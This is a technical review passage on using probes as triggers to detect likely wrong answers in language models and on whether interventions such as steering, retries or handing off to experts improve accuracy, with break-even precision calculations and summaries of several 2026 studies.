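Xun recommends reporting how often a gate fires on the inputs it is meant for. An overall firing rate of 7% could look reasonable if nobody checked which inputs it came from. A useful log records, for every input, its type, its score, and whether the trigger fired. The developer can then compare the firing rate for each type with the rate seen in calibration. This comparison needs no gold labels, and in the GPT-4o-mini test it would have revealed the tenfold difference between the two kinds of question.

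A trigger can fire at a stable rate and still fire on the wrong cases, so the developer also needs to label a small random sample of both fired and unfired cases. Even a few known failures can expose a gate like Xun's, because a trigger that catches half of all failures would miss ten independent ones in a row only about one time in a thousand.

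## Whether intervening on a trigger improves answers

Intervening can lower a model's accuracy even when the trigger fires mostly on wrong answers. Accuracy improves only if the intervention corrects more answers than it spoils.

### The break-even precision

Suppose a trigger flags *N* answers and a share *p* of them are wrong, so *p* is the trigger's precision. The action has a repair rate *r*, the share of flagged wrong answers it makes right, and a break rate *b*, the share of flagged right answers it makes wrong. It repairs *rpN* answers and breaks *b*(1 − *p*)*N*, for a net gain of

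$$N\left[rp - b(1-p)\right]$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{b}{r+b}$$

If intervening repairs 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to and breaks 10% of the right ones, the trigger's precision must exceed 25% for accuracy to improve. If it breaks 30% of the right ones, precision must exceed 50%.

Intervening on every answer is the same as using a trigger whose precision equals the model's error rate, so a retry that helps on hard problems can lower accuracy on easy ones. The rule also applies to handing flagged questions to a human expert. If the expert correctly answers the same share *h* of the questions the model got wrong and of those it got right, then *r* = *h* and *b* = 1 − *h*, and the break-even precision is 1 − *h*. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, handing over the flagged questions raises accuracy when more than 10% of the model's answers to them are wrong.

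### Extending doubtful solutions

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to apply the rule. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps. Just before the model wrote its answer, a logistic regression used the residual vector and its change since the previous step to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for scores based on output probabilities and 0.65 for the number of steps. Features from the first few steps were much less predictive, so this trigger can act only when the reasoning is nearly over.

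When the trigger fired, one of the actions inserted a new step marker where the answer should have started. This repaired 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and broke 14 that were right. The trigger fired on 12.3% of the 1,319 test questions, or about 162, so about 72 of the flagged solutions were right. The action therefore repaired 29% of the wrong solutions it was applied to and broke 19% of the right ones. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if more than 40% of flagged solutions are wrong, and about 56% were. The net gain of 12 answers matches the reported rise of 0.91 points.

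Sun and colleagues also tried other actions with the same trigger. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Action | On every question | Only when the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a new step marker | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert a promise to check step by step | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert a sentence starting "Wait" | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert a sentence starting "Hmm" | −36.00 | −0.61 |
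| Steer away from stopping, last layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steer away from stopping, middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

The trigger's precision is 56% throughout the right-hand column, but inserting "Wait" or "Hmm" still lost eight or nine answers each, so those two actions must need a higher precision to break even. The trigger helped most with the most harmful actions. With steering, which did little harm, it gained only four or five answers over steering on every question. The large losses from inserting sentences on every question may be partly a formatting problem, because the new text interrupts the model just as it is about to write the answer marker.

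The first row also shows why a developer should measure the break rate on flagged answers. Inserting a step marker on every question reduced the number of right answers by 21. If it added 12 on the flagged questions, as before, it lost 33 on the other 1,157. That means it broke perhaps 3–6% of the unflagged right answers, compared with 19% of the flagged ones. Flagged right answers seem easier to break, so a break rate measured on all questions would be too low for them.

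### Detectable errors that resist correction

For the 3-billion-parameter model from Yuan and colleagues, an oracle-triggered retry raised accuracy by only one point, and retrying every question lowered it from 60% to 57%. If that one-point gain includes every repair, the retry fixed 2.5% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones, so a trigger would break even when about 73% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A good trigger might reach that precision, but even a perfect one could not gain more than one point.

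They also used their error-detecting probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem by keeping the one with the lowest error score:

| Model | Random choice | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The probe's AUROC of 0.95 may overstate how well it can choose between solutions to the same problem, because recognising hard problems can raise the AUROC without helping with that choice. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

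Steering away from the probe's error direction raised the smaller model's accuracy from 53% to at most 56%, but lowered it to 47% at the highest strength. The larger model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at that strength. Yuan and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies residual vectors from a correct solution into a new attempt. Blending the copied vectors equally with the new attempt's own reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

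Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic but not causal. The patching result only weakly supports this, because the patch made the output incoherent and so disrupted much more than the error signal. They also claim that every intervention failed, but subtracting the error direction on problems with mixed outcomes raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a set of 15 problems, which would make the gain two more correct answers, too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

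The majority vote shows that many of the errors were correctable. An oracle trigger that used the vote only when the smaller model's first answer was wrong would have reached at least 75%, compared with 61% for a retry. The retry was a poor choice, so its failure is weak evidence about what a trigger could achieve with a better action.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested steering more extensively on medical exam questions. Liu targeted "overthinking", defined as a wrong answer to a question that Llama-3.1-8B gets right in at least six of ten attempts. These failures should be good candidates for repair because the model usually answers the same questions correctly.

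A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. This signal was weak, since always guessing the more common class would score 66.7% and the probe recognised only 34% of overthinking cases. Liu's abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but balanced accuracy in the detailed results is 62.3%.

Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, using vectors from average right and wrong answers, the probe's weights and the end of the prompt, at one or several layers. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors tailored to the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). The steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail. A vector pointing away from what all the failures had in common lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

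Most of these versions steered without a trigger, but Liu also tested steering only when the probe fired and found no significant improvement on 300 questions. The probe's score for a question had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on it, so a stricter threshold would not have helped either.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer questions at all. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. A small neural network that learned to adjust each vector separately did better, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct answers wrong, for a gain of 2.8 points. The null results therefore apply to fixed steering vectors, not to every intervention on the residual stream.

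A separate probe, trained to predict whether an answer was right, was useful for abstention. Its AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five scores that need no extra model call. When the model declined the 40% of questions with the worst scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. These figures imply that about 59% of the declined answers were right, so passing those questions to a fallback raises overall accuracy only if the fallback answers a larger share of them correctly. A majority vote over ten samples reached 72.7% without declining any questions, but took ten times the computation.

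### Steering towards a decoded answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, had much more success on a task where a probe can decode the answer itself. Each prompt pairs nouns with action words, for example "engine: paint" and "garden: measure". The prompt then has some filler and ends with "The task for engine is:". Models often name the wrong action word. The researchers trained a linear probe on the residual vector at the last token to predict the right word, using labels from the program that generated the prompts. With eight pairs per prompt, the probe named the right word in about 32% of the cases that 14 models got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight at random.

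The trigger fires when the probe's answer differs from the model's, so there is no threshold to set. The system then adds a vector that points from the average residual vector for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. It needs no gold labels at run time. As a detector, the disagreement score had a higher AUROC than the model's confidence, by 0.079 on average, but its lead of 0.025 over entropy was within the margin of error. The main advantage of using disagreement rather than entropy is that the probe also supplies an alternative answer.

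The steering tests used six pairs and a longer filler. The last column shows what the same method achieved when it steered towards the correct answer instead of the probe's:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Repaired with correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 21% | 88% |
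| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% | 100% |

The average gain was 16.8 points over all eight models and 22.0 over the six that started below 85%. The vector's direction mattered, since random vectors of the same length repaired only 2–18% of wrong answers.

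Some of the gains depend on how often the models were initially wrong. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of right answers became wrong and 31% of wrong answers became right. Accuracy still rose because 68% of the model's initial answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model with an initial error rate below about 54% would have lost accuracy.

Even steering toward the correct target repaired only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's failures, so a better probe could not have helped much with this kind of steering. In another experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's answer into the prompt before the question, and the model's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%. The two experiments had different settings, but the result suggests that the choice of intervention was a large part of the problem.

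The task is artificial, and its answers are single words from a short list, so a developer could simply output the probe's answer without steering the model. The steering result is more valuable as evidence that the decoded information can influence what the model writes. Experiments with longer reasoning traces would test whether steering has practical use.

A follow-up paper, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), applied the method to versions of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. After 8,000 training steps, steering lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. After 143,000 steps, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. In the larger model, steering lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 19.0% early in training and raised it from 32.1% to 59.7% at the end.

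Ravulapalli and Chadha also counted how many of the smaller model's failures each target repaired:

| Training steps | Failures | Correct target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

None of the interventions worked at 1,000 steps. At 8,000 steps, steering toward the correct target repaired 80% of the 298 failures, while steering toward the probe's target repaired only 19%. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe's target is correct, so the difference of 183 repairs means that the probe's target was wrong in at least 183 failures.

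Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that they cannot tell from their saved totals how much of the later improvement came from better targets and how much from the model becoming easier to steer. A separate set of trials suggests that better targets played a large part, since the probe predicted the right answer for 23% of the model's errors at 8,000 steps and 83% at 143,000.

### Steering towards typical correct reasoning

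AdaRAS, the system from Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, improves accuracy without decoding an answer. It works on individual neurons, the numbers computed inside the feed-forward blocks:

1. The model solves each training problem several times, and AdaRAS pairs right solutions with wrong ones to the same problem.
2. For each neuron, it calculates the difference between its average activation in right solutions and in wrong ones.
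3. It keeps only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, and picks those with the largest differences. About 50 neurons worked best, or 0.03% of the total.
4. A classifier reads the model's activations on the prompt and predicts whether it will fail. Its AUROC was 0.83 on problems from AIME.
5. If the classifier predicts a failure, AdaRAS pushes the chosen neurons towards their values in right solutions at every token.

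The trigger needs no gold labels at run time, but its neurons and classifier both depend on correctness labels. Because it fires before the reasoning starts, it can detect problems the model is likely to get wrong but not the point where a solution goes wrong.

AdaRAS raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on all ten mathematics and coding benchmarks. The largest gains were on AIME 2024, from 47.8% to 60.9%, and AIME 2025, from 40.9% to 54.5%. These percentages fit test sets of 23 and 22 problems, so each gain is three problems. Without the classifier, AdaRAS solved one fewer problem on the 2024 set and two fewer on the 2025 set, and such small differences are very little evidence about the trigger. The best steering strength also differed between the two sets, and if Dong and colleagues chose it on the test problems, the gains are somewhat inflated. A larger AIME collection gives better evidence for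 the system as a whole. On that collection, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.7% with Qwen3-1.7B and from 68.7% to 76.7% with Qwen3-4B, which fits 8 and 12 more correct answers out of 150.

Sun and colleagues also steered the model towards typical correct reasoning. They averaged the residual vectors of correct solutions at each step to obtain an "ideal trajectory". If a new solution strays too far from it, the system moves the vector back towards the average for that step. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step GSM8K problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, while at least 97% of correct answers stayed correct. These percentages are consistent with 171 and 65 problems, which would mean 18 more correct answers in total. Accuracy barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer.

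### Does the system need a target?

These mixed results may mean that steering works when the probe identifies what to steer towards. The probe in *Legible Failures* picks out a particular answer, whereas the probe from Yuan and colleagues detects only that the current answer is wrong. None of these studies tested this idea across different tasks, so it needs checking against the individual cases.

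The follow-up on Pythia supports it, because after 8,000 training steps the correct target repaired four times as many failures as the probe's target. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) also supports it, in a study of models that must choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. Knowing that a choice is wrong identifies the right one when there are two options, but not when there are four. Li and Li therefore trained a detector to recognise specific mistakes, such as calling a tool when the model should decline, and gave each mistake its own steering vector.

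On 548 test requests with Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Using the vector for a different mistake produced a net loss of 17, so the target mattered. But random vectors produced a net gain of 14, which suggests that some of the improvement came from disturbing the model in any direction.

AdaRAS and the ideal trajectory count against the strict version of the interpretation, since both raised accuracy without a decoded answer. They do have a weaker target, the model's average state during correct reasoning. Several of Liu's vectors also pointed towards the average for correct answers, but they failed. AdaRAS changes only a few neurons and the ideal trajectory has a different average for each step, while Liu added the same vectors on every question. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

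Task difficulty is another possible explanation. In *Legible Failures*, the model only has to retrieve the right answer from the prompt, while a medical question or a mathematics problem requires several inferences. Liu's questions would allow a direct test because their answers are single letters, so a probe could decode the letter and the system could steer towards it. Liu steered only towards correctness and away from types of failure. On current evidence, a decoded answer makes steering more likely to work but isn't necessary.

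### When a changed answer counts as a repair

Li and Li argue that an intervention counts as a repair only if it produces a net gain, the decisions it corrects end up at the right option, and decisions that were already right stay right. They also require enough evidence to support the last two claims.

An intervention can replace one wrong option with another, which a count of correct answers does not show. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined. Steering changed the decision in 52 of them, and 38 of those changes (73%) led to the right option. A simpler method that adjusted the output scores had almost the same net gain, but only 64% of its changes led to the right option. The remaining changes led to another wrong option.

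The rate of damage to right decisions depends on which decisions are counted. With Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention produced a gain of 55, but it broke 52 of the 93 already-right decisions on which the trigger fired, or 56%. Dividing by all right decisions gives a much lower rate, because the trigger did not fire on most of them. The lower rate describes the effect on the system overall, but a user whose request triggers the intervention needs to know the 56%. Li and Li's formal test uses the lower, more lenient rate, and they report that none of their settings would pass a limit based on the decisions on which the trigger fired.

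The requirement for evidence excluded two models with positive results. With Gemma-2-9B, 63% of the changed decisions ended at the right option, but that appears to be 17 out of 27, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 78%. The gains of three problems on AIME are likewise too small to establish a repair. For three of their models, Li and Li also fixed their vectors, thresholds and strengths before opening the test set. None of the 59 random vectors they compared did as well, which gives a p-value of 1/60 (0.017).

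A repair should also transfer to new tasks, but its trigger and action may not transfer equally well. Sun and colleagues' predictor had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K, but only 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Their steering vectors from GSM8K still raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more correct answers out of 500. AdaRAS neurons chosen on AIME worked at least as well on seven other benchmarks as neurons chosen separately for each one.

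A weaker trigger can still improve accuracy on a harder task. Sun and colleagues' model gets 64% of MATH-500 wrong, so flagging answers at random would have 64% precision, above the 40% needed to break even if the repair and break rates stayed the same. On an easy task, the same drop in precision could make intervening reduce accuracy overall.

The method in *Legible Failures* transferred less well when the rule changed. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probe's accuracy on failures fell close to chance, leaving no reliable target. In tests on four smaller models with a fixed layer, even the correct target repaired only 13–38% of failures.

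Transfer tests should also include tasks the model already handles well, because an intervention there can spoil many more answers than it can fix. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct answered 94.1% of the pairing questions correctly without intervention. Accuracy fell to 88.8% when Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's answer into every prompt, and to 91.4% when they did so only if the trigger fired.
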